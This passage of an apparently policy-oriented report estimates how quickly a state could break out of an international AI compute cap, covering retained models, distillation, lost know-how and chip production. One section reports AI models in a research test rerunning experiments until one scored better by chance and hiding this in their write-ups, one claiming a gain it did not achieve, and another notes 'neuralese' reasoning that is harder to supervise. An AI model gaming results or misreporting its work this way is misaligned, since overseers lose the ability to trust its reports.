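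The formula's largest omission is research compute. Developers also use compute to test designs in many small experiments, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs, including post-training, with total spending on research and development compute at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

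| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share, for example, falls to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu also warn that a share of spending is not a share of FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Spending is arguably the better measure for breakout time, because it buys hours of chip use, which a violator with a fixed number of chips has to ration.

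If a violator had to repeat the whole research programme on the same 100,000 chips, the total time would rise from 38 days for final training alone to about 170 days at MiniMax's ratio, 310 at Z.ai's and 390 at OpenAI's. These estimates are high for an experienced developer, which already has a working design and would not need to explore every alternative again. They also include some research that served other products or later models. A violator that repeated a run it had completed before the cap would need few new experiments, but it would obtain only the model it had before.

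MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits the idea that followers can avoid most experiments by copying the leaders, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Epoch AI points out that both Chinese companies still spent much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they could learn from published research and from the leaders' models.

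More chips do not remove all of these delays, since the results of one experiment often determine the next. Berg and Ho note that a developer must complete scaling experiments and trial runs before committing to a much larger model, and they suggest that these steps help explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and required more human effort than expected. After a hardware failure, engineers can usually resume from a recent saved copy of the weights. A flaw in the design may force them to start again, which could double the training time. A violator could shorten the final testing, but a government that feared losing control of its own model would have reason to test it fully.

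### Leaving lawfully after notice

A party could also withdraw from the agreement as its terms allow and then train without breaking any rule. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and maintained that only one day of notice remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

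The value of a notice period in a compute cap agreement depends on what the departing party may do before it ends. Suppose a party has 100,000 chips, needs four months to rewire them and 38 days to train, and must give four months' notice, the period Finke recommends. If it is allowed to rewire during the notice period, it will finish training a little over five months after giving notice, no later than if it had openly broken the agreement that day. If it must wait until the notice expires to start rewiring, it will take about nine months.

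The notice period adds the most time when a party's chips are already connected and ready. That party could finish in about six weeks by violating the agreement, but would need more than five months if it observed the notice period. If it gave notice, the other parties would also know its intention from the first day, so they would lose no time to detection or confirmation.

However, governments would have a weaker case for sanctions against a state that withdrew lawfully than against one that broke the rules. They could still restart their own programmes, and a short notice period would let them do so quickly. But it would also help a state that had planned from the outset to leave as soon as it was ready. A withdrawal clause could reduce this trade-off by keeping inspectors and network restrictions in place until the notice expires.

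### The range of estimates

The table below combines these stages for 100,000 chips and 10^26 FLOP. It assumes one week to convert a site that already has a training network and four months to rewire one that does not. The last column adds a full research programme at OpenAI's ratio.

| Stage | Network and design ready | Network needed | Network and research needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the chips | 7 days | 120 days | 120 days |
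| Experiments | 0 days | 0 days | 354 days |
| Pre-training and post-training | 38 days | 38 days | 38 days |
| Total | 45 days | 158 days | 512 days |

The third total would be lower if researchers ran experiments while engineers rewired the site. All three would be higher if a run failed or the equipment arrived late.

For a party that is ready to train, breakout time depends mainly on the ratio of required compute to chips. With a million chips, the first total falls to about 11 days. With 10,000 chips, it rises to about 380 days, as it also does if training requires 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 chips. Inspectors can count the chips, so the main source of uncertainty in this case is the compute that a dangerous capability requires, which is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Negotiators would face the same problem if they used the formula in reverse to set a limit on chips.

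The number of chips matters much less for a party that has to rebuild its network. Increasing it from 100,000 to a million shortens the second total only from 158 days to about 124, because rewiring takes up nearly all the remaining time.

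## Improving models kept under a training cap

The estimates for open breakout assume that a violator trains a new model from scratch. Both proposed agreements would let parties keep using their existing models, so a violator could skip pre-training and improve the best one it has. The retained model could also help with the research.

Researchers measure such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the original training compute would have had to increase to get the same result. If a technique raises a model's test score from 50% to 60%, and reaching 60% without it would take five times as much training compute, the gain is fivefold. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) calculated this gain for the techniques of the time in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Most techniques had gains of more than fivefold and some more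 than twentyfold, while the fine-tuning they required typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The figures come from other researchers' experiments, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure. Many of the gains are also narrow. For example, a model that learns to use a calculator improves at arithmetic and little else.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

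OpenAI's recent history suggests how much developers can improve one base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, and for 18 months its flagship models improved through post-training alone. A cap on pre-training imposed just after GPT-4o would not have prevented these improvements.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates the gain for the first models trained to reason at length. Its researchers fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores, then used it to estimate how much training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. Their central estimate was a tenfold gain, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold, and the reasoning training added less than 20% to training compute. That training and the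 models' longer answers contributed about equally, so each would account for a roughly threefold gain. The gains were largest in areas such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and about a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement.

A tenfold gain would shorten breakout considerably. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it would be equivalent to a new run of 10^27 FLOP, which takes 100,000 H100-equivalents about 290 days. Reinforcement learning with a fifth of the original compute would take the same chips about 23 days, even at 10% utilisation. With 10,000 chips, the new run would take eight years and the reinforcement learning about 230 days.

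However, a violator cannot get the same gain twice, and the frontier models of late 2026 have already had extensive reinforcement learning. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* notes that developers could at first increase the compute for this stage 10 or 100 times before doubling their total training compute. That room for growth is running out. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports the coding company Cursor's disclosure that its model Composer 1.5 used more compute for reinforcement learning than its base model had used for pre-training. Another tenfold increase from there would take more than ten times the compute of the original pre-training, and any cap that counts post-training would cover it.

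Fine-tuning a model for a single skill takes much less compute than training it originally. Davidson and colleagues estimated that teaching one model to use several software tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute, and that teaching another to use a web browser took about 0.01%. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, those shares are 10^23 and 10^22 FLOP.

Newer methods also let a model learn more from each attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model only a score. SDPO, the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), also uses written feedback, such as error messages, that explains why an attempt failed. *Denser ≠ Better*, a follow-up study, found that SDPO can speed up specialisation in one field but does not prevent the model from forgetting other skills, and that the model's performance can collapse on unfamiliar material. These drawbacks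 would matter to a commercial developer, but might not matter to a government that wanted help with a single type of weapon.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student usually remains somewhat weaker, so distillation alone is unlikely to take a party beyond the best retained model. Distillation matters more to a party that can use a strong model but does not hold its weights, as when Chinese developers distill American models. A small student also takes less compute to run, so the same chips can run more copies.

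Davidson and colleagues estimated that one form of distillation improves a model about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, while using 2.5% of the student's original training compute. MIRI's newer *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers every way of catching up. It estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls about sixtyfold annually, compared with the threefold and sixfold rates used earlier. The calculation counts only a model's own training, so it includes gains from a teacher model in the student's efficiency. At a sixtyfold annual decline, a follower could match a 10^26 FLOP model within MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP after about 14 months. The rate applies to catching up with an existing model and may be a poor guide to how quickly anyone could surpass it.

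### Longer reasoning and scaffolding

A model can also do better without any change to its weights by reasoning for longer. This takes no training compute, but it multiplies the compute needed for each answer. In Epoch AI's data, extended thinking increased the output of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 10 to 20 times. A model with a trillion weights uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so 10^23 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for post-training, would be enough for 50 billion tokens of reasoning.

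Longer reasoning can be a better use of scarce chips than more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that developers need about 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more reasoning. If the relationship follows a power law, 10 times more reasoning would match 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that the data behind the estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. A violator would still need compute for reasoning on every problem, so a small stock of chips might be enough for one weapon design but not for a large staff of AI researchers.

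Scaffolding, the software around a model, can matter as much as the model's training. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes two ways of running GPT-5.6 Sol on an ARC test, which measures reasoning on unfamiliar tasks. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model produced a sixth as many tokens. Much of this gain probably came from removing a handicap, so it is not evidence that better software could triple the score again. Still, the result suggests that an inspector could badly underestimate a retained model by testing it with poor software.

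The table sets the estimates from 2023 beside the later evidence. Percentages of compute refer to the original training of the model being improved.

| Method | Compute needed | 2023 estimate | Evidence from 2025–26 | Does a training cap catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Under 20% at first, over 100% in one later case | Over 130× on some language tests, nothing on many | About 10×, including longer reasoning | Yes, if it counts post-training |
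| Fine-tuning for one skill | Often 0.01–1% | Over 20× for tool use | Faster specialisation, with some forgetting | Often not |
| Distillation | About 2.5% | About 10× | Part of a possible 60× annual fall in the cost of catching up | Only for large students |
| Longer reasoning | No training, 10–20 times more output | Over 9× | About 3×, as half of the 10× above | No |
| Scaffolding | No training, running costs vary | Over 10× on a coding test | From 13.3% to 38.3% on an ARC test | No |

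The rows overlap and the tests differ, so multiplying the gains together would overstate the total.

### Retained models as researchers

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method by themselves (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, without internet access, to find a post-training method that beat a strong baseline. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved with SDPO, a method neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of that improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it did. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and hid or played this down in their write-ups. Two newer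 models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also failed to match SDPO's improvement.

A violator therefore could not have relied on these models to invent new methods. But the test covers only one innovation, and each attempt used little compute. If the GPUs were H100s at 40% utilisation, 3,000 GPU-hours would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the level at which MIRI's draft requires monitoring. A violator could make many such attempts without any one exceeding that threshold.

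Models do better when the goal is a single number and each trial is quick. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days and found about 20 that together made it roughly 11% faster. Open-ended research is harder for them. *Evaluations and Measurement* covers CRUX, a Princeton project in which the researchers behind unpublished studies graded agents' attempts at the same questions and rejected the agents' papers.

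METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the numbers. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

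Outsiders cannot check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measured tasks have clear answers, and METR is unsure how far the result extends to other work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate also relies on models that rivals cannot see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that one can argue from the public models alone that the pace has not changed apart from one jump.

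Epoch AI's and METR's results are compatible, since Epoch AI tested models working alone and METR studied a company with many experts and a very large supply of chips. An established developer that broke out openly would be more like Anthropic than like a model working alone. In the slowest of the earlier estimates for open breakout, experiments took 354 of the 512 days. If help from retained models halved the number of experiments needed, the total would fall to 335 days.

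A hidden project would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI could partly make up for that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from METR's estimate to the effect on researchers. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods. Since the growth of training compute did not speed up, methods must have been improving about two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and experimental compute contribute equally, then

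rate of progress in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

and AI must have multiplied the effective labour by the square of two to three, or four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of twelve.

By the same formula, a tenfold increase in labour would offset a tenfold cut in experimental compute. If AI assistance multiplied its labour by ten, a project with a hundredth of a leading developer's chips would improve its methods at √(10 × 0.01), or about a third, of the developer's rate before AI assistance. Without that help, it would manage a tenth. Cotra calls the model very simple, and it is probably too favourable to the hidden project, because the AI researchers have to run on chips that a small project would need for its experiments.

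### Restricting post-training and the weights

The MIRI draft sets a separate limit on post-training, equal to 0.1% of the compute used to train a 10^26 FLOP model. Reinforcement learning on the scale of the first reasoning models would use up to 20% of that compute, or up to 200 times the limit. Many narrow fine-tuning runs would stay within the limit, and it does not apply to longer reasoning or scaffolding. The limit would have to cover all the post-training a model receives, because otherwise a developer could split one long run into many short ones. Inspectors may struggle to enforce it, since most of the computation in reinforcement learning consists of running the model, which can look like ordinary use.

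Because this kind of limit leaves gaps, Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, so that protective measures apply before a model reaches the level considered hazardous. This implies that a treaty should judge a retained model by what it could do after a skilled team improved it. If post-training and better software could improve a model as much as ten times more training compute would, a model trained with at least a tenth of the compute needed for a dangerous capability would already be too strong to let the parties keep.

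The parties could place such models in joint custody. An international body might hold the weights in monitored data centres, where people could use the models but not copy or retrain them. Users could still distil a model from its answers, and a government could seize a data centre on its own territory. Dividing the encryption keys among several parties would make seizure less useful. Copies made before the agreement are a greater problem. Inspectors can search for thousands of chips, but nobody can prove that every storage drive holding the weights has been found.

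Destroying a model's weights has the same problem with hidden copies, but it prevents a party from using the official copies in an open breakout. One proposal, published before the US–China summit of September 2026, would cap capability at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach a dangerous one. The author suspects this requires destroying at least the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. If someone later leaked a more efficient training method, the parties might have to destroy the next strongest models as well. The proposal also allows some trade-off between models and chips, so parties could keep a stronger model if they accepted fewer chips.

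Destroying a model's weights delays a violator longer if it has fewer chips left. A violator with 100,000 chips and its old data and code could repeat a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it would need about 290 days. In both cases it would have to work with weaker AI assistants. Destroying weights is therefore of limited use unless the agreement also cuts chip holdings.

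Negotiators would also have to agree on which models are too strong. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, which a rival government would probably lack.

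### Openly released models

No agreement can recall a model whose weights are already public. Anyone may have downloaded them, and many copies will be on unlisted drives. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are both openly available, and MIRI estimates that the latter took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Both exceed what MIRI's draft agreement would allow for any new model. Every violator can therefore start from at least the best open models, whatever happens to the closed ones.

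The destruction proposal put open models six to eight months behind the leading closed ones in September 2026. Destroying every closed model would therefore set a violator back by about that much progress. Regaining it could take longer, because developers made that progress with very large numbers of chips. In Gan's model, a project with a quarter of the research compute moves half as fast, which would stretch the delay to 12 to 16 months. The violator could no longer catch up faster through distillation, because the stronger models it would have distilled from would be gone.

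Developers can keep releasing stronger open models, which any violator could use, until an agreement restricts new releases. If negotiations took a year and open models kept pace, the best of them would be stronger than the closed models of September 2026.

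## Whether frontier know-how survives a pause

The estimates for open breakout assume that the violator still knows how to train a frontier model, which might not be true after ten or twenty years under a cap. Many of the engineers who ran the last large training jobs would have retired or moved to other work, and relearning their skills would lengthen breakout time. A pause could also shorten breakout time if researchers kept finding better methods that nobody was allowed to use.

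Some know-how is written down in papers, training code and logs of past runs, which are easy to copy and last as long as someone keeps them. The people who run very large training jobs also have skills that no document fully records, which sociologists call tacit knowledge. For example, they can judge whether a sudden rise in training error will correct itself or whether to go back to an earlier copy of the weights. AI models are a newer store of know-how, because a retained model can explain old code, adapt it to different chips or do some of the engineering itself.

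### The case that nuclear know-how can fade

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a state that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent much of what it once knew. The argument, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), concerns a break of about two generations.

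Part of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Physicists already understood most of the nuclear physics in 1943, and much of the remaining work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

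MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer programs left out important physics, and that a prediction within 25% of the measured explosive yield was pretty good. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and found that it could not capture what designers knew. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

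Other countries found the American atomic bomb hard to copy. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb, yet Soviet scientists took four years to build their version, slightly longer than the original project took. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium, and the British bomb still took five years.

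These comparisons overstate the effect of missing skills, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the record cannot show how many months or years design alone takes. The designers they interviewed may have had a motive to stress judgement and experience, since many opposed a ban on nuclear testing. However, computer specialists at the same laboratories did not claim that their programs were enough, though they might have been expected to defend them.

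The argument has other limits. Scientists in a later programme know that the task is possible and which routes have worked, which is why the Soviet team could concentrate on plutonium first. Work on civilian reactors and conventional weapons maintains related skills. A crude bomb might require much less skill than the sophisticated ones the interviewees designed.

### Fogbank and faster recoveries

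When the United States refurbished the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, it had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified material the warhead contains. The country had last produced Fogbank decades earlier. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had left. The agency had also dismantled the production plant, apart from a small pilot facility.

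NNSA allowed two years to relearn the process, but the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time available. In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort did not fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The cost overrun was $69 million, including $23 million for a substitute material and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready.

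Sources disagree about how much of this was due to lost knowledge. NNSA's account, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), denies that anyone forgot the recipe but concedes that the departure of experienced staff made the restart harder. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, a Los Alamos journal stated that NNSA had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of the material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames bad management, and GAO gives this view some support by noting that the plant's late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly. Lost skill probably made the restart risky, and poor management then used up the time set aside for relearning. NNSA recovered the process about eight years after deciding to do so.

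Newcomers can sometimes learn a great deal from documents. In the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. But nobody built it, and the Soviet and British teams had their worst difficulties when building their bombs.

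Iran's nuclear programme recovered quickly from the limits set by the JCPOA. The agreement had let Iran keep enriching uranium, so its engineers were still in practice when it expanded the programme after 2018. For a compute cap, too, the work that an agreement permits may matter more than how long the agreement lasts.

### How quickly AI skills would fade

Frontier AI companies have coped well with losing people. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI lost both its chief scientist and its chief technology officer in 2024, yet both still train leading models. New laboratories have also caught up fast. xAI started in 2023 with researchers from established companies and by February 2025 had a model that competed with the best. DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, released R1 in January 2025 with a staff drawn mainly from Chinese universities.

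These companies caught up during a boom, when they could hire people with recent experience, buy working tools and learn from rivals' published research. A laboratory starting after a twenty-year pause would have fewer of these advantages.

No one has published a reliable count of the people who can run a frontier training job. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model credits fewer than 200 researchers and engineers, and only some of them would have been essential to the main run. Suppose a country has 300 such people when a pause begins, a tenth of those remaining leave the field each year, and nobody replaces them. About 177 would remain after five years, 105 after ten and 36 after twenty. A government could also call back some of those who had left. On these invented numbers, a country would take decades to run out of people who had done the work, although those who remained would be out of practice.

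Permitted work would slow the loss of know-how. Companies that serve models to millions of users would still have to replace failed chips, maintain fast networks and write efficient low-level code. The MIRI draft would also let developers keep training small models, but engineers would get much less practice at keeping 100,000 chips working on one job for a month. Even the largest permitted run would finish within hours on that many chips, before some of the problems of a long run could appear. Plan A lets large-scale training continue, so these skills would hardly fade.

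Rusty skills would delay a violator mainly through slower training and failed runs. If a team achieved 20% utilisation instead of 40%, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would take 58 days instead of 29. If it then discovered a flaw at the end and had to start again, the total would be 116 days. This rough calculation suggests that a former frontier developer with its old code would lose months, whereas the British and Soviet bomb programmes took years. AI engineers also get far better feedback than weapons designers did, because a training run records its error at every step, while a nuclear test destroys the instruments near the explosion. A country that had never trained a frontier model would probably take longer, though the experience of the new laboratories of 2023 suggests under two years in good conditions.

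### Retained models as a store of skill

Although people forget, a stored model could still do everything after twenty years that it could do on the day the pause began, because its weights do not change, provided that someone kept chips and software that could run it. A country's know-how therefore could not fall below what its best retained model could supply. If a company had trained that model on its own code, run logs and engineers' discussions, the model might also have absorbed some of the skill that staff never wrote down as rules.

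In the 1990s, MacKenzie and Spinardi described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human expertise into machines. This barrier was greater when programmers had to write out the rules themselves. Current models learn from examples instead, although the examples must still contain evidence of the skill.

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the most important parts of model training still depend on people. If a pause began in late 2026, the models would therefore retain much of the routine engineering know-how but less of the judgement. Almost no know-how would be lost if the pause began after AI could run the whole process. Negotiators who wanted know-how to fade would have to remove the models that contain it, which neither proposed agreement does.

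Relying on stored expertise can make people overconfident, as happened at the nuclear laboratories during a pause in testing that began in 1958. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees recalled that people came to trust the computer programs more as experienced colleagues left. When testing resumed three years later, one test showed that designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. A government that relied on old models could likewise overestimate its readiness to train, though it would find this out early in its first large run.

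### Methods that nobody may use

A pause could also leave a defector better equipped than when the pause began. Under Plan A, companies may research new methods but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that a defector could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once, gaining an immediate advantage over parties still using the permitted ones.

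Some methods may attract a violator because they make a model harder to supervise. Current models mostly reason in text that people can read. They might reason more efficiently in strings of numbers, which researchers call "neuralese", and Forethought suggests that this could let smaller models do the work of larger ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta told METR that they did not use such designs, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR researcher. If an agreement banned these designs, a violator could still use them.

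A violator's initial gain would depend on the kind of method. Better scaffolding could improve a retained model within days. A better pre-training method would help only after a new training run, but it would make that run shorter. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP when the pause begins, or 290 days on 100,000 chips. If research continued to cut the compute required threefold each year, five years of unused methods would shorten the run to just over a day. If restrictions slowed the reduction to 1.5-fold a year, the run would still shrink to 38 days.

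These figures assume that the methods work at full scale the first time, which is unlikely if nobody has tested them at that scale. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's online discussion guessed that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute. If so, a ban on large experiments would prevent most of the stock of methods from accumulating. The earlier finding that eight H100s would have sufficed for about half of past innovations suggests that a ban would prevent less of it. The stock would grow faster under Plan A than under the MIRI draft, because Plan A allows large experiments and keeps adding chips.

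Forethought leans towards first halting the growth of chips and letting capabilities rise slowly through better methods. Developers would use new methods, so fewer would lie idle. The main breakout risk is that methods leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do. Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only with a lot of compute, and designing software and chips together so that the best software runs badly on other hardware.

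### Publishing research or restricting it

Plan A requires near-total openness in research. Anyone could see the training code, model designs and experimental results that an AI company's researchers see, although model weights and customer data would stay private. Planned Obsolescence argues that this would make compliance much easier to check, because outsiders, including researchers at competing companies, could spot violations as they happened.

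Publication shortens breakout time for everyone, including countries outside the agreement, but it also helps the parties estimate one another's breakout times. If all of them know the best methods, no government has to guess whether a rival has a secret one that cuts the required compute tenfold. Publication could shorten response time too, since a government that decided to restart its own programme would already have the same methods as the violator. Planned Obsolescence concedes that the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China through publication.

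A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion wanted governments to restrict AI research roughly as the United States has long restricted military radar technology. Only researchers with security clearances would have access, and Chinese officials and researchers would work inside American laboratories, and vice versa. The critic argued that most advances in AI had depended on people sharing their ideas freely, so preventing this would slow the whole field. Such restrictions matter most if someone might discover a method efficient enough to produce a dangerous model on modest hardware, because no limit on chips could preserve breakout time once that method was public.

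Another commenter objected that the American and Chinese governments would both know of any such method, and either could use it in secret. Restricting the method would keep it from companies and smaller states but would do little to lengthen the breakout time of the two countries with the most chips. The project's side added that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and the evidence that a system is safe, but it was open to stricter rules if governments had the will to adopt them.

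A ban on large-scale AI research should preserve breakout time better than secrecy or publication, because it would leave fewer unused methods and give engineers less practice, but it would also stop safety research that needs large models. The case for publication is stronger if monitors can find nearly all the chips, because a violator would then know the best methods but have little hidden hardware to run them on. If violators probably have many hidden chips, each published improvement would make those chips more dangerous.

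## Making new chips after leaving a cap

The estimates so far assume the violator has a fixed number of chips, but a party that leaves a cap could also make more. A state with working AI chip factories could add large numbers within months. If those factories had been dismantled under the agreement, the state would need years to replace them.

### From silicon wafer to server

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto it with light, other machines etch the patterns and add material, and the cycle repeats through many layers. The fab then cuts the finished wafer into processors, which the industry calls logic chips. The most advanced chips need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC does about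 90% of the world's advanced logic fabrication.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked to deliver data very quickly. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce it. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers, with networking and cooling, and engineers install these in a data centre.

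No country has all of these steps on its own territory at the leading edge, so the estimates below assume that the violator keeps the cooperation of every company it needs. China, which is developing its own supply chain, is a separate case.

### Which step limits output

In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. AI companies could get more logic chips by outbidding phone makers, whereas more packaging or HBM required new production lines. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck until early 2025, and memory was after that. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay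 for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Memory is probably still the tightest step. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027* (Sean, 2026) reports that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory, and that capacity for stacking the chips is growing much more slowly than HBM prices. The other steps also have little spare capacity. TSMC's chief executive called its packaging capacity "extremely tight" in July, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's two most advanced logic processes were also in short supply by September.

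These shortages are relative to the demand of an industry that buys millions of chips a quarter, and a violator might need far fewer. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, to more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so factories added about 10 million. That took around 600,000 packaging wafers, or one for every 17 H100-equivalents. At that rate, a batch of 100,000 would take about 6,000 wafers. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts TSMC's packaging capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If an agreement closed 95% of those lines, the rest could still package 100,000 H100-equivalents in a month.

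### How long each step takes

Epoch AI's supply chain model places logic fabrication about 16 weeks before an AI chip ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before. An advanced wafer typically spends three months or more in the fab before those 16 weeks begin, so a chip that starts as a blank wafer would ship after roughly seven months. A fab can move urgent wafers to the front of every queue, which might save a government some weeks.

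Chipmakers rarely shut down advanced fabs on purpose, so there is little evidence on how long an idle line takes to restart. Engineers would have to test and adjust every machine before the line produced usable wafers. If the owner had kept the line powered and clean, this might take weeks. If the equipment is intact, a reasonable upper limit seems to be the one to two years that a new fab needs to reach full output.

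Packaging capacity grows faster than fab capacity. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and the company plans to reach 260,000 by 2028. The equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. With installation and testing, a new packaging plant probably takes a year or more. New memory capacity may take longer, since Epoch AI expects a shortage that began in 2025 to last through 2027 despite very strong demand.

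A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, according to TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, whom SemiWiki quotes. In April 2026, TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) described the building for the company's second Arizona fab as complete, but volume production was not due to begin until the second half of 2027. A company that also has to develop a new manufacturing process needs five to seven years in all, Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

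### Switching factories to AI chips

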